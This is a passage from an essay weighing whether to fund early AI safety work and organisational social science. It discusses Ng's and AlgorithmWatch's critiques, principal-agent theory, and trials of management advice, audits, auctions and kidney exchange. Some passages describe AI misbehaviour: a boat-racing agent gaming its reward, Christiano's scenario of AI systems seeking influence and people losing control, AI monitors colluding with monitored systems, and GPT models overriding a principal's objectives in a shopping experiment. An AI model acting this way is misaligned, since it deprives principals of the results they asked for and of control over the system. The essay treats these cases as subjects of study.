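Nearsightedness is most serious if early researchers study the wrong kind of system altogether. Andrew Ng had a similar concern in mind when he made his comparison to overpopulation on Mars. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that people might one day colonise Mars and suffer terribly from pollution there, but that it isn't productive to work on that now. Dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, he said, so far off "that I don't know how to productively work on that". In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added that we hadn't even landed on the planet yet. He worried more about machines displacing workers.

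He also had a technical reason. Translation programs had by then processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than any person could read, and still translated much worse than people did. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. If so, a method for controlling the programs of 2015 might be useless for controlling human-level AI.

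Russell replied that the right time to start depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it, because we can't say in advance how long the work would take. He also thought Ng's comparison misleading, because companies and governments are already putting enormous resources into more capable AI, while nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. He wrote that a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

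Russell is right about dates, but his reply is less convincing about whether early work would be productive. Once astronomers had found the asteroid, they could work out its path, and engineers could soon list things to try. Ng complained that he had no such list for AI, and some of what happened next supports him. In his 2019 article, Russell says the trouble with the standard approach to AI is that machines pursue a fixed objective that people have specified and are bound to specify badly. By 2023, Aschenbrenner considered a similar picture, which he associated with Bostrom, out of date because developers can't even give a trained model an objective of their choosing. Even if someone had spent the intervening years perfecting ways to specify the right objective, developers couldn't yet have used them.

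The more general worry, that a capable system may end up pursuing something its makers did not intend, still applied after this change. The specific methods were at risk of becoming obsolete, as one would expect from Ord's argument. Aschenbrenner therefore had little hope for abstract theory unconnected to real models. He had much more hope for choosing methods that might still work on superhuman systems and testing them on existing ones. He thought such experiments had made the subject far more of a real science than it had been five years earlier.

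So Ng's objection was stronger in 2015 than it is now. *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026) reports that he still expects a long wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a near-synonym for advanced AI. He may be right, but a forecast of decades is no longer enough to show that there is nothing productive to do. A sceptic would now have to argue that results from current models will not carry over to later ones, which has to be judged method by method.

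### The AlgorithmWatch critique

Other critics object to the reasoning behind the whole effort. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They take long-term risks seriously, but have several objections to how longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, argue for working on them.

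Loi and colleagues object to technological determinism. They argue that people who assume AGI is coming ask how to align it with human values and stop asking whether anyone should build it, or who should control it. They also object to false precision. When even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by a virtually endless number of future generations, it outweighs any present concern, yet the 1% comes from asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened. They add that this arithmetic only looks neutral, because dignity and justice are harder to quantify than deaths. They think the result benefits AI companies, which can present themselves as responsible because they study distant dangers, while avoiding accountability for present harms.

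The best answer to Loi and colleagues is to make the case for early technical work without counting endless future generations. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A research programme that cut that chance by a thousandth, from 1% to 0.999%, would save 80,000 lives in expectation. That is a large but finite number, and a funder could compare it with what the same money would do in hospitals or courts. Both the 1% and the thousandth are guesses, and Loi and colleagues are right to distrust them. But because the estimate is finite, another use of the money could do more good, so the estimate doesn't override every present concern in the way they describe.

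This also answers part of the complaint about neutrality. Someone who puts individual rights before total welfare can object to an AI company exposing everyone to a risk of death without their consent, without any calculation about future people. The case for early work also doesn't require AGI to be inevitable, only likely enough to be worth preparing for. The remaining point about determinism is a good one, though. If a society could decide not to build the most dangerous systems, then work on making that decision possible competes with technical research for the same money, and might be a better use of it.

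Loi and colleagues have less evidence that attention to distant risks is taking resources away from present ones. In job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2025, they found fewer research openings on the effects of AI on society than on scenarios they considered speculative. This shows what two companies were hiring for that week, but not how they would otherwise have spent the money. Loi and colleagues also say that accountability work and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other. They think a method that treats existential risk as categorically more important prevents this, but the finite version of the argument doesn't treat it that way.

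Scepticism about superintelligence doesn't always lead to AlgorithmWatch's priorities either. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, advocates intervention because he thinks companies are running reckless experiments in pursuit of superintelligence. He wants them to follow common-sense safety protocols, which someone who believes in the danger would also want.

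### What "early" can still mean in late 2026

Ord's 2014 advice covered roughly the next ten years, so by his own schedule the balance should now be moving towards direct research. In 2014 he relied on expert surveys that gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a July interview with Rob Wiblin, his own median for AI that transforms the world was 2038, and he couldn't rule out its arrival in nine months. Daniel Kokotajlo, interviewed by Rodriguez and Cox, gives an earlier median, the end of 2028, for the full automation of AI research.

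In the worked example, the researcher should do the work herself if Kokotajlo is right and train other people if Ord's median is right. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that nobody should plan around a single date, and that slow investments such as building the field and doing foundational research keep much of their value. For instance, a book with a one-in-five chance of coming out too late keeps 80% of its expected value. This assumes the book would be about equally useful whenever advanced AI arrives. If it would have been most useful in the futures where it comes out too late, it loses more than a fifth of its expected value.

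A funder can therefore no longer call a project early just because advanced AI doesn't exist yet. The project is early only if it can finish while people can still act on the result, and for some work that may be a matter of months. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to check what a model is doing. Ord considers this an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety. He thinks research that made models more capable but their reasoning unreadable could be among the most harmful ever done, and he would ban reasoning that nobody can monitor today. A study of how far people can rely on this written reasoning would still be early if it appeared before developers switched to unreadable designs. After the switch it would be much less useful, even if advanced AI turned out to be decades away.

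## Whether research on organisations also helps with advanced AI

Some researchers think a funder does not always have to choose between the two, because one project can both improve existing institutions and help people control advanced AI. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects the principles of agency to be the same at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics could improve technical alignment research. This claim is weaker than Shpitser's claim that failing with organisations would leave no hope for AI, because it only requires some results to carry over.

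A project that serves two purposes should come first only if its combined benefit is greater than that of the best project serving one. Suppose the best project on government yields 10 units of near-term benefit and nothing for AI, while the best technical project yields 10 units of protection against AI and no near-term benefit. A joint project that yields 6 of each is worth 12 and should come first, but one that yields 4 of each is worth 8, less than either single-purpose project. A funder who counts protection against AI three times as heavily would prefer the technical project even to the better joint one, by 30 to 24. Joint projects therefore mostly suit funders who give the two aims similar weight, and only if much of the research on organisations also applies to AI.

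### Experiments on the people who judge AI

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, start from the premise that human values are hard to write down as rules. Training a model on people's ratings avoids this problem, but the ratings are often biased or ill-informed, and the model will learn these faults. Researchers need experiments on people to find out how bad the faults are and whether asking differently would help.

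Irving and Askell's main example is debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. In their illustration, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of either point but can judge both. Irving and Askell hope that true answers are easier to defend in a debate, in which case people could supervise systems that know more than they do.

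How well debate works depends a lot on the judge. A judge who checks facts, and who drops a bias once a debater exposes it, should reach better verdicts than she would alone. Debate may make her verdicts worse if she welcomes any evidence for what she already believes, because the debaters are trained to win and could do so by appealing to her prejudices. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms the verdicts of those below it, though they call this only an intuition.

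"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed studying judges without using any AI, by having people play the debaters. Safety researchers at the time were often limited to video games and simple robotics, while the problems with human judges might appear only in ordinary conversation about difficult questions. OpenAI announced that it was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists to do it. Now that language models can argue about almost anything, there is less need for people to play the debaters, but the judges still have to be people.

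This is a good reason for alignment researchers to work with social scientists, though mostly not with those who study ministries and companies. Irving and Askell include economics and political science among the useful fields, but their questions are about how individuals reason, which mainly psychologists study. Their argument alone gives a funder no reason to pay for another study of government purchasing.

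### Two tasks and one measurement

The closest link between AI and the economics of organisations is the principal-agent problem. A principal wants an agent to do something for her but can't see everything the agent does. If she pays the agent for the things she can see, she may get more of those than she wanted and less of everything else.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about agents with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In the standard example, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores will spend more time on test practice and less on things like creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may produce better teaching, even though it gives teachers no financial reason to try harder.

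A small example shows how bad this can get. Imagine an agent who willingly gives two units of effort for a fixed salary and splits them evenly between two tasks. Let *m* be the effort on the task that the principal can measure and *u* the effort on the other one. The result is worth the smaller of the two:

*Value = min(m, u)*

On a fixed salary, *m* and *u* are both 1, so the value is 1. If the principal pays for each unit of *m* and nothing for *u*, the agent moves both units of effort to the measured task. Now *m* is 2, *u* is 0, and the value is 0. A principal who looks only at measured output will see that it has doubled and think the scheme is a success. Even if the bonus led the agent to put in a third unit of effort, that unit would go to the measured task too, and the value would still be 0.

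This happens because each task is useless without the other. If the value were *m* + *u*, the principal would get 2 either way, and the third unit would be pure gain. So the lesson applies to AI only where neglecting one part of a job can ruin the result. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot sent for coffee. It has two tasks, fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room, though the designer thinks of them as one. A robot that does only the first has failed.

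In reinforcement learning, developers give a system a numerical reward for what it does, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it with the points it earned. It learned to score highly by circling around some targets without ever finishing the race. This is very like the teacher who only practises tests, because the reward depended on points and not on finishing.

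The remedy of paying a fixed salary carries over less well. A teacher paid this way still teaches because she has other motives, such as liking her pupils or wanting a good reputation. A system trained only on rewards has no such motives, so removing the reward for points would not make it race the boat properly. Language models are a partial exception, because developers train them on human writing before rewarding them for anything, and they pick up habits from it. Mild rewards may disturb those habits less than strong ones, so using them would be a little like paying a salary.

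Rewards in training also change the system itself, and the changes remain after the rewards stop. Wages mostly don't have this effect. If the school drops its bonus, the teacher can go back to her old lessons, because the bonus changed what she did and probably left her aims alone. The lasting change is an advantage in one way, because no employer can build an employee who cares about the right things. But it also adds a second way for things to go wrong, since the reward may differ from what people want and the system's eventual goal may differ from the reward. Contract theory is about the first gap. Aschenbrenner's complaint that developers can't give a model an objective of their choosing is about the second, which theories of pay barely address.

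Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI's interests can conflict with its designer's even though the designer sets its goals, which they call a "seemingly critical difference" from the human case. They reason that once training has begun with a faulty reward, the system can do well by that reward while leaving people worse off. This much conflict doesn't require a superintelligent machine, as the boat example shows.

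### What a contract leaves out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard faulty rewards as routine and largely unavoidable. Economists compare real contracts with an ideal one that states what the agent will receive for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write such a contract, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't check every fact. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover hurricanes or rotten peas. Reward designers face much the same difficulties, and they don't know how to teach a system some of the things they would like to reward.

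Human contracts work anyway, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with an example. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A person whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, because law and custom fill the gap in her contract. She knows that she might have to pay for the vase or lose her job, and she would probably feel bad about breaking it.

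They conclude that any robust solution for AI will also need to draw on norms from outside the reward. They don't mean a fixed list, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, for example, protecting the vase matters much less. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) likewise draws on the economics of principal-agent problems and the common law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. He applies them to AI systems that can already browse the internet and carry out tasks with little supervision.

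Research on law and custom can therefore help to specify what an AI system ought to do in situations its instructions don't cover. Whether it also helps to make the system act that way is less clear. The worker with the boxes both knows the norm and has reasons to follow it. Language models have become fairly good at identifying norms since 2018, and most would label knocking over a vase as something to avoid. But courts and employers get people to follow norms through money, jobs and shame, and an AI system lacks these incentives unless training has given it something similar.

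### How corporations differ from superintelligences

Benthall compared AI to a whole corporation because that is a better comparison than a single employee for a system that can do many things at once. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* lists ways the comparison fails. The AI it considers is an extreme one, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips.

| | Corporation | Superintelligent AI |
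|---|---|---|
| Speed | No faster at thinking than its employees | May think and act faster than people can react |
| Copying | Has to hire more people | Can run more copies of itself as computing power grows |
| Coordination | Employees pull in different directions and have to explain things to each other | Copies cooperate perfectly |
| Self-improvement | Can't redesign its employees' minds | Can improve its own basic algorithms |
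| Human staff | Consists of people with their own interests and limits | Doesn't consist of people |
| Rivals | Faces companies and governments of similar ability | May gain a large lead over everyone else |

Corporations easily outdo individuals at work that can be divided. No single engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. But if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than to find its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. AISafety.info similarly argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded. This supports Shpitser's view that people can understand what organisations are doing, since a corporation's plans are ones that somebody on its staff could think of.

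An organisation's dependence on human staff probably matters most for control. Governments restrain companies partly by putting pressure on the people inside them. A chief executive may hold back from a profitable crime because she could go to prison, and Arbital notes that even tobacco company employees might object to a plan that would kill them too. Research on whistleblowers or directors' personal liability is about how to use this pressure. It would be little use against an AI system with no employees, but it applies directly to the company that builds the system.

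Arbital's list describes an extreme case. Today's AI systems still need people to supply their electricity, computers and money, so in that way they are closer to a corporation than to the paperclip maker. Perfect cooperation between copies is a guess. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for economists, lists coordination failures and outright conflict as risks from groups of AI systems. The differences in the table are therefore better treated as things to check for in a given system than as proof that the comparison is worthless.

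### Hanson's defence of agency theory

Hanson, the economist whose doubts about runaway AI had impressed Benthall, thinks agency theory is a reason to worry less. He wrote *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* in reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano feared that AI systems would increasingly pursue whatever is easy to measure, that some would start to seek influence for its own sake, and that people would eventually lose control.

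Hanson took this as a prediction about agency rents, the extra income an agent can get because others don't see everything it knows and does. He found it plausible that rents and other losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If you lose a tenth of what your agent produces, you keep 90 when it produces 100 and 180 when it produces 200, so you are better off with the more capable agent even though you lose more to it. Hanson understood Christiano to fear that the losses would grow so much faster than the gains that people would end up with less than they started with.

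Hanson said that nobody had found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Economists usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and their models still tend to predict modest losses. He also doubted that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help running a kingdom would be worse off with smarter advisers. Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent", and he thought anyone who believes AI is radically different from the cases in them should have to argue for that view.

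Carlier and Davidson addressed that challenge in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*. They asked Christiano, who did not think his scenario involved unusually high rents. In his scenario, the main loss comes later, when AI systems use the wealth and influence they have accumulated. A theory of rents doesn't cover that loss, just as a theory of wages doesn't cover an employee who spends her normal wages on a gun and shoots her employer.

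Carlier and Davidson also considered accidents, where an AI system does something terrible that nobody had thought of. In an example from Russell's book, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a catalyst that works quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. The great majority of principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, so such accidents can't happen in them. Carlier and Davidson searched for models in which the agent reasons better than the principal and found only two papers. They didn't describe how they searched, as one reader complained, so there may be others.

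The modest losses that Hanson cites are therefore weak evidence. A principal who understands everything the agent might do would never agree to terms that she expected to leave her worse off than having no agent. The usual models include such a principal, so they rule out expected disaster by assumption, and the number of papers that use them does not make the evidence stronger.

Hanson replied in the comments that the same complaint applies to any theory, because every theory rests on assumptions. He said that real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, and that economists would have had good reason to model this if it explained a large share of real agency problems. Carlier and Davidson answered that the economists they spoke to didn't learn much from such models, because the conclusions follow almost immediately from the assumptions. Hanson pointed out that this is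 also true of supply and demand, which is still useful. He is right about that, but using such a model for AI would require assuming an answer to the main question in dispute, whether there is a catastrophic action that nobody has noticed.

History may have more to offer here than theory. Stuart Armstrong, another critic of Hanson, observed in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that economists seldom if ever list the overthrow of a ruler among agency problems. Someone in the discussion there suggested comparing how often advisers deposed child monarchs with how often they deposed adult emperors. Similar rates would be some evidence that a wide gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser doesn't make overthrow more likely. Carlier and Davidson likewise recommend studying guards who killed the leaders they were protecting. These projects are small and cheap, and a historian could learn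 something relevant to AI from them.

A 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll, which the guide for economists mentions, comes closer to the case of an unaware principal. Carroll studied a principal who doesn't know everything the agent could do, and found that the best contract gives the agent a fixed share of the output. This protects the principal. Suppose the agent gets half, and a plan they both know about produces 100 and costs her 10 in effort, leaving her with 40. She will switch to a secret plan only if it leaves her with at least 40, so it has to produce at least 80 on average, which gives the principal at least 40 too.

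This protection depends on the assumption that no action can severely harm the principal. A secret plan might take no effort and have an even chance of producing 200 or causing a loss of 1,000, with none of the loss falling on the agent. The agent expects to make 50, which is better than 40, so she goes ahead, and the principal can expect to lose 450. Britain's AI Security Institute has asked economists what arrangement would be best when the principal has to choose between a lower chance of catastrophe and a more useful AI system. No one has answered this yet, but an answer would be a real contribution from economics to AI safety.

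### Safer AI or just faster AI

The computer scientist Andrew Critch also wants technical researchers to think more about society, but for a different reason. He distinguishes alignment from what he calls existential safety, the prevention of risks from AI comparable to human extinction. He thinks most alignment research concerns one person and one AI system, and that this is not enough. Even if every company had a system that did exactly what the company wanted, the systems could together do terrible damage, much as factories can poison a river without any of their owners wanting to.

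He goes further and argues that most progress in alignment does little for existential safety, because companies can sell a system sooner once it does what customers want, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties about its use. He scored ten areas of AI research out of ten and called the scores entirely subjective. The last column of scores was a forecast he made in about 2020.

| Research area | Helps existential safety | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
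|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation (avoiding unintended harm during a task) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (basic theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
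| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training AI systems to interact) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning (teaching AI what people want) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Preference learning covers much of what Irving and Askell hoped to improve, so people who want more social science in AI safety can still disagree about the value of a whole field. Critch expects companies to use preference learning mainly for products and advertisements. He prefers research that prepares for what he calls governance demands, meaning public pressure on companies to, for example, make AI fair or make sure it doesn't cause extinction. A company can resist such a demand by saying that nobody knows how to meet it. This is much easier if the necessary technique is ten years away than if researchers have already published it.

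Whether alignment research speeds up deployment depends on what companies would do without it. If they would hold back a system they couldn't control, better alignment brings its release forward. If they would release it anyway, alignment makes the release safer without leaving society less time. Critch's score of 1 seems too low unless companies would nearly always hold back.

The same objection applies to research on organisations. A study that taught hospitals to adopt AI quickly could bring near-term benefits, but it would also speed up deployment. The guide for economists predicts that some economists will reduce the risks of AI while others make them worse, and advises them to choose topics carefully. Fields with high marks can have this problem too. Critch expects companies to use interpretability to develop products faster, and says he may become less excited about it if most of the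 work serves that purpose. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, discuss possible harmful side effects of each of 29 research directions and don't guarantee that any of them will be helpful. A funder would do better to consider who will use a result, and for what, than to rely on the field's mark.

### Which lessons carry over

The lessons about incentives apply to AI mainly as warnings. An AI developer can learn from the two-task example to look for what a reward leaves out, and to be suspicious when the measured score suddenly improves. Economists' remedies transfer less well because many of them rely on what the agent already wants.

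A partial exception is what economists call selling the firm to the agent. The agent then keeps the profits, and so has a reason to care about everything that affects them, including things no contract mentions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask whether a photo-tagging system should likewise be rewarded for wider results, such as avoiding bad publicity. Google's software had tagged Black people as gorillas, a disaster that might barely lower a narrow accuracy score. Wider rewards would penalise more mistakes of this sort, though a system that perfectly protected a company's reputation could still harm people whose complaints never reached the news.

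Research on oversight is more promising. The example of the Punjab monitors is a reason to examine the incentives of any AI system that checks another, and the AI Security Institute asks economists how to stop such a system from colluding with the one it monitors. But the worst a purchasing officer was likely to do was overpay, so the officers' success with more autonomy doesn't show that AI systems should have more.

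Economic theory also suggests less obvious things to test. In a model by Aghion and Tirole, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, an agent has less reason to gather information if a well-informed boss is likely to overrule it. An AI system that expected people to intervene might similarly do less to find or share the information they need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also think that a system's willingness to ask for human input might be a sign of good alignment, since a badly aligned system has more to lose from being overruled. But they acknowledge that a badly aligned system could ask only about harmless matters.

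Researchers can try out such ideas on existing models. A comment under Hanson's post describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, who gave models a simple online shopping task in which the model's leanings conflicted with its principal's objectives. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the principal. Those models are old now, but an economist could repeat the experiment on new ones far more cheaply than running another trial in a ministry.

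Research on bargaining transfers most directly to cases where the parties are still people. AI companies that race each other have a reason to cut corners on safety, and economists can study that race, and the liability rules that might slow it, without comparing AI to anything else. It also helps to study causes close to the catastrophe. The guide for economists traces a path from economic growth to inequality, then to voters, to regulation, to the race between companies, and finally to catastrophe. If half of any effect were lost at each of these five steps, only about 3% would remain. Studying the race directly avoids the first four steps.

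It is harder to learn about bargaining between AI systems by studying humans. Some of these systems may be able to read one another's source code, which no human negotiator can do, so economists will need new theory for them. Each interaction also has to be very safe because there are so many of them. Critch calculates that for even a 55% chance that a million operations all avoid disaster, each has to be about 99.99994% safe.

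Research on organisations helps least with shaping an AI system's goals. Economists who study pay and supervision usually take people's goals as given, while AI developers have to produce a system's goals and then find out what they produced. Psychologists can improve the human judgements used in training, but technical researchers have to find out which goals the training produced.

A grant on organisations can count as work on AI if it deals directly with AI companies and their regulators, or if someone plans to test the result on AI systems. A trial of whether inspectors become less careful when they depend on the people they inspect would qualify if the researchers then repeated it with AI systems in both roles. Another trial of safety committees in clothing factories may be well worth paying for because it could help the people who work there, but that alone would not make it work on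 AI.

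## What measured benefits economics and social science have produced

A trial of that kind has to justify its funding by helping people soon. Supporters of social science often say they can prove that their work does this, and they have some good evidence. Economists have run randomised trials inside companies, Brazil's government has chosen towns for audit by lottery, and hospitals and ministries use market rules that economists designed. But a trial measures a programme's effect on the people in it, and the value of that effect can be very different from the value of the knowledge a research funder pays for.

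### Management advice in Indian weaving firms

The strongest case for research on companies comes from a trial at 17 large textile firms near Mumbai, all family-owned, with about 270 employees each. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to a random selection of the firms and compared their plants with those of the other firms (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013). Managers collected a lot of information without using it. Among the plants due to receive help, 93% recorded defects in the cloth, but only 29% checked the records daily and none had a standard system for acting on them.

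Every plant in the experiment received a month of diagnosis and a list of recommendations. The treatment plants also received four months of help with 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as routine maintenance and daily meetings about quality. These plants increased their use of the practices by 38 percentage points, compared with 12 for the plants that received only the diagnosis. More than 100 plants outside the project didn't change on average, so the diagnosis alone probably did some good, and comparing the two groups misses that benefit.

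Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Workers spoiled less cloth, looms broke down less often and firms kept less stock. Bloom and colleagues estimated that this increased annual profit by about $325,000 per plant, roughly doubling profitability. Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of business trials, lists the cost as $75,000 per treatment plant after a 50% discount. Even at three times that price, the advice would have paid for itself within a year. The size of the productivity gain is less certain than its direction, because a working-paper version of *Does Management Matter?* estimated it at 11%.

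Consultants at one leading firm used to assume that such improvements lasted about three years. For *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2018), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues went back in 2017, and all 17 firms agreed to take part again. This is the average share of the 38 practices that plants were using:

| Plants | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and four months of help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
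| Diagnosis only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The plants with more help had lost 40% of their improvement, and the others 66%. The gap between them narrows in the table, but after adjusting for each plant's starting point, Bloom and colleagues estimated an effect of about 20 percentage points in both 2011 and 2017. They and the consultants had recorded their predictions beforehand and had expected a steeper decline.

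The evidence on long-run performance is thinner. The budget covered only two months of the consultants' time, too little to extract output figures from each firm's log-books, so Bloom and colleagues counted looms per employee instead. By 2017 this ratio was 51% higher than in the control firms. They inferred that labour productivity was 35% higher from the relationship between looms and output in a survey of 113 textile firms. The inference is plausible, but they did not measure productivity directly. Employment also appears to have fallen by about 23%, though with so few firms this could easily be chance. If the fall was real, some of the gain to owners came with fewer jobs, and a funder who cares mainly about poor workers should value that gain less than the profit figure suggests.

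The improvements also depended on particular people. A change of plant manager accounted for more than half of the practices that treatment plants dropped. Firms copied the new methods from their treatment plants to their other plants, but few practices demonstrably spread from one firm in the study to another. Bloom and colleagues think firms had not adopted these profitable methods earlier mainly because they lacked information, yet a successful demonstration at a nearby firm did little to inform them. The trial is therefore very good evidence that intensive advice helped the firms that received it, but much weaker evidence that publishing the result helped anyone else.

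### Anti-corruption audits in Brazil

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities to audit through public lotteries, held alongside the national lottery. In each chosen municipality, 10 to 15 auditors spend a week or two checking receipts, inspecting building works and finding out whether federally funded services were delivered. One school they visited had gone a year without the lunches it was supposed to provide. The auditors' reports go online and to the police, prosecutors and courts.

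The lottery made the programme almost as useful to economists as a trial of their own. Nobody knows how much corruption there is in a municipality until auditors look for it, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities audited in the same round. Chance alone determined which of them had been audited before. Those that had were found to have about 8% fewer acts of corruption than those being audited for the first time.

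Avis and colleagues converted this effect into money using the average municipality's federal transfers of 15 million reais a year, and the finding that about 30% of audited funds were missing. Eight per cent of the missing money is about 355,000 reais a year. Mayors also seem to have learnt from audits elsewhere. Where there was a local AM radio station, each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%. Including such effects raises the estimate to about 567,000 reais. Both estimates assume that the money stolen falls in proportion to the number of irregularities, which may not be true if mayors give up many small frauds and keep one large one.

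Fear of prosecution seems to explain most of the effect. An audit increased the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction, by about 20%, and in a statistical model of mayors and voters, the threat of legal action accounted for 72% of the fall in corruption. But audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as badly kept documents or poorly stored medicines. Avis and colleagues could not completely rule out that mayors had become better at hiding corruption, but this is less likely because they found no shift towards other types of fraud or areas of spending.

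Audits may also affect bureaucrats less than politicians. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied bureaucrats under the same programme and found a short-run improvement only in managerial practices. It lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities. Avis and colleagues summarise similarly mixed evidence from other countries. In Indonesian villages, the certainty of an audit reduced missing funds by 8 percentage points from 24% of reported spending. In Puerto Rico, audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption, but the effect later wore off.

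It is also hard to credit economics with the 355,000 reais because Brazil's government set up the audits itself, and economists measured their effect afterwards. Their research produced a benefit if it persuaded Brazil to keep the programme or another country to copy it, or if it led to better audits. For example, Avis and colleagues' model implies that raising the chance of an audit by a tenth would reduce corruption among first-term mayors by 14.6%. A minister could use that figure, although it comes from a simulation rather than from the lottery.

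### Selling the airwaves

Economists have a stronger claim to credit when they design the programme themselves. The standard example is the simultaneous ascending auction, which the American economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee helped to devise for selling radio spectrum, the frequencies that mobile phones and other wireless devices use. The difficulty is that the value of one licence to a company depends on which others it can get, and on what they cost. The auction deals with this as follows:

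1. The seller offers all the licences at once. Each company pays a deposit, which determines how much it may bid for.
2. In each round, companies bid on whichever licences they like, and each new bid has to beat the standing one by a minimum amount.
3. The seller announces the highest bid on every licence, and companies can change their plans before the next round.
4. A company that bids on too little loses some of its right to bid later, so nobody can sit quietly and wait for the end.
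5. Bidding stays open on every licence until a round passes with no new bids on any of them. The highest bidders then pay what they bid.

Suppose a government auctions two licences at the same time, one for the north of a country and one for the south, and no company wants more than one. Company A values the north at $50 million and the south at $45 million. Company B values them at $60 million and $40 million. Company C wants only the south, which it values at $30 million. A and B first compete for the north. Once the north costs over $5 million more than the south, A gains more by bidding on the south, where it competes with C until C drops out at $30 million. By then the north costs about $35 million. B wins the north, A wins the south, and the government collects about $65 million. If the government had sold the north first and the south a month later, A would have had to guess the price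 of the south before deciding when to stop bidding on the north.

The $65 million in revenue is mostly a transfer from the companies' shareholders to taxpayers. The gain in welfare is the extra value people get from the licences because the right companies hold them. If the government had given out the licences by lottery, A might have got the north and C the south, for a total value of $80 million. The auction produces $105 million, so the gain is $25 million. The revenue also adds to welfare because it lets the government collect less in tax, and taxes discourage some work and investment. If every dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 20 cents, $65 million of revenue saves $13 million. The total gain is then $38 million, a little over half the revenue. It would be smaller if the lottery winners soon sold their licences to the companies that could use them best, which often happened after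 American lotteries for mobile-phone licences in the 1980s.

The United States first used the new auction in 1994 and has since raised tens of billions of dollars from sales of this type. Many other governments have adopted versions of it. Economists' advice clearly changed what governments did. How much welfare that advice created is harder to establish, because a country can't sell the same licences again under the old rules to see who would have got them.

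The design has weaknesses too. A company that needs two licences together can win only one and pay more for it than it is worth on its own. Open bidding also lets rivals signal to each other which licences not to bid on. Later designs allow bids on packages of licences, which helps with the first weakness but makes the auction more complicated.

### Swapping kidneys

Many people with kidney failure have a friend or relative who is willing to give them a kidney but has an incompatible blood or tissue type. Kidney exchange matches these patient-donor pairs with one another. Hospitals enter each patient and donor into a database, and a computer program draws an arrow from one pair to another whenever the first pair's donor could give to the second pair's patient. It then looks for cycles, which are paths along the arrows that return to the starting pair.

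Suppose there are three pairs:

- Anna has blood type O, and her husband has type A.
- Ben has type A, and his sister has type B.
- Carla has type B, and her brother has type O. His blood type would suit her, but she has antibodies that would attack his kidney.

If the tissue tests are favourable, Anna's husband can give a kidney to Ben, Ben's sister can give one to Carla, and Carla's brother can give one to Anna. Three people who could not use their own donors then each receive a kidney.

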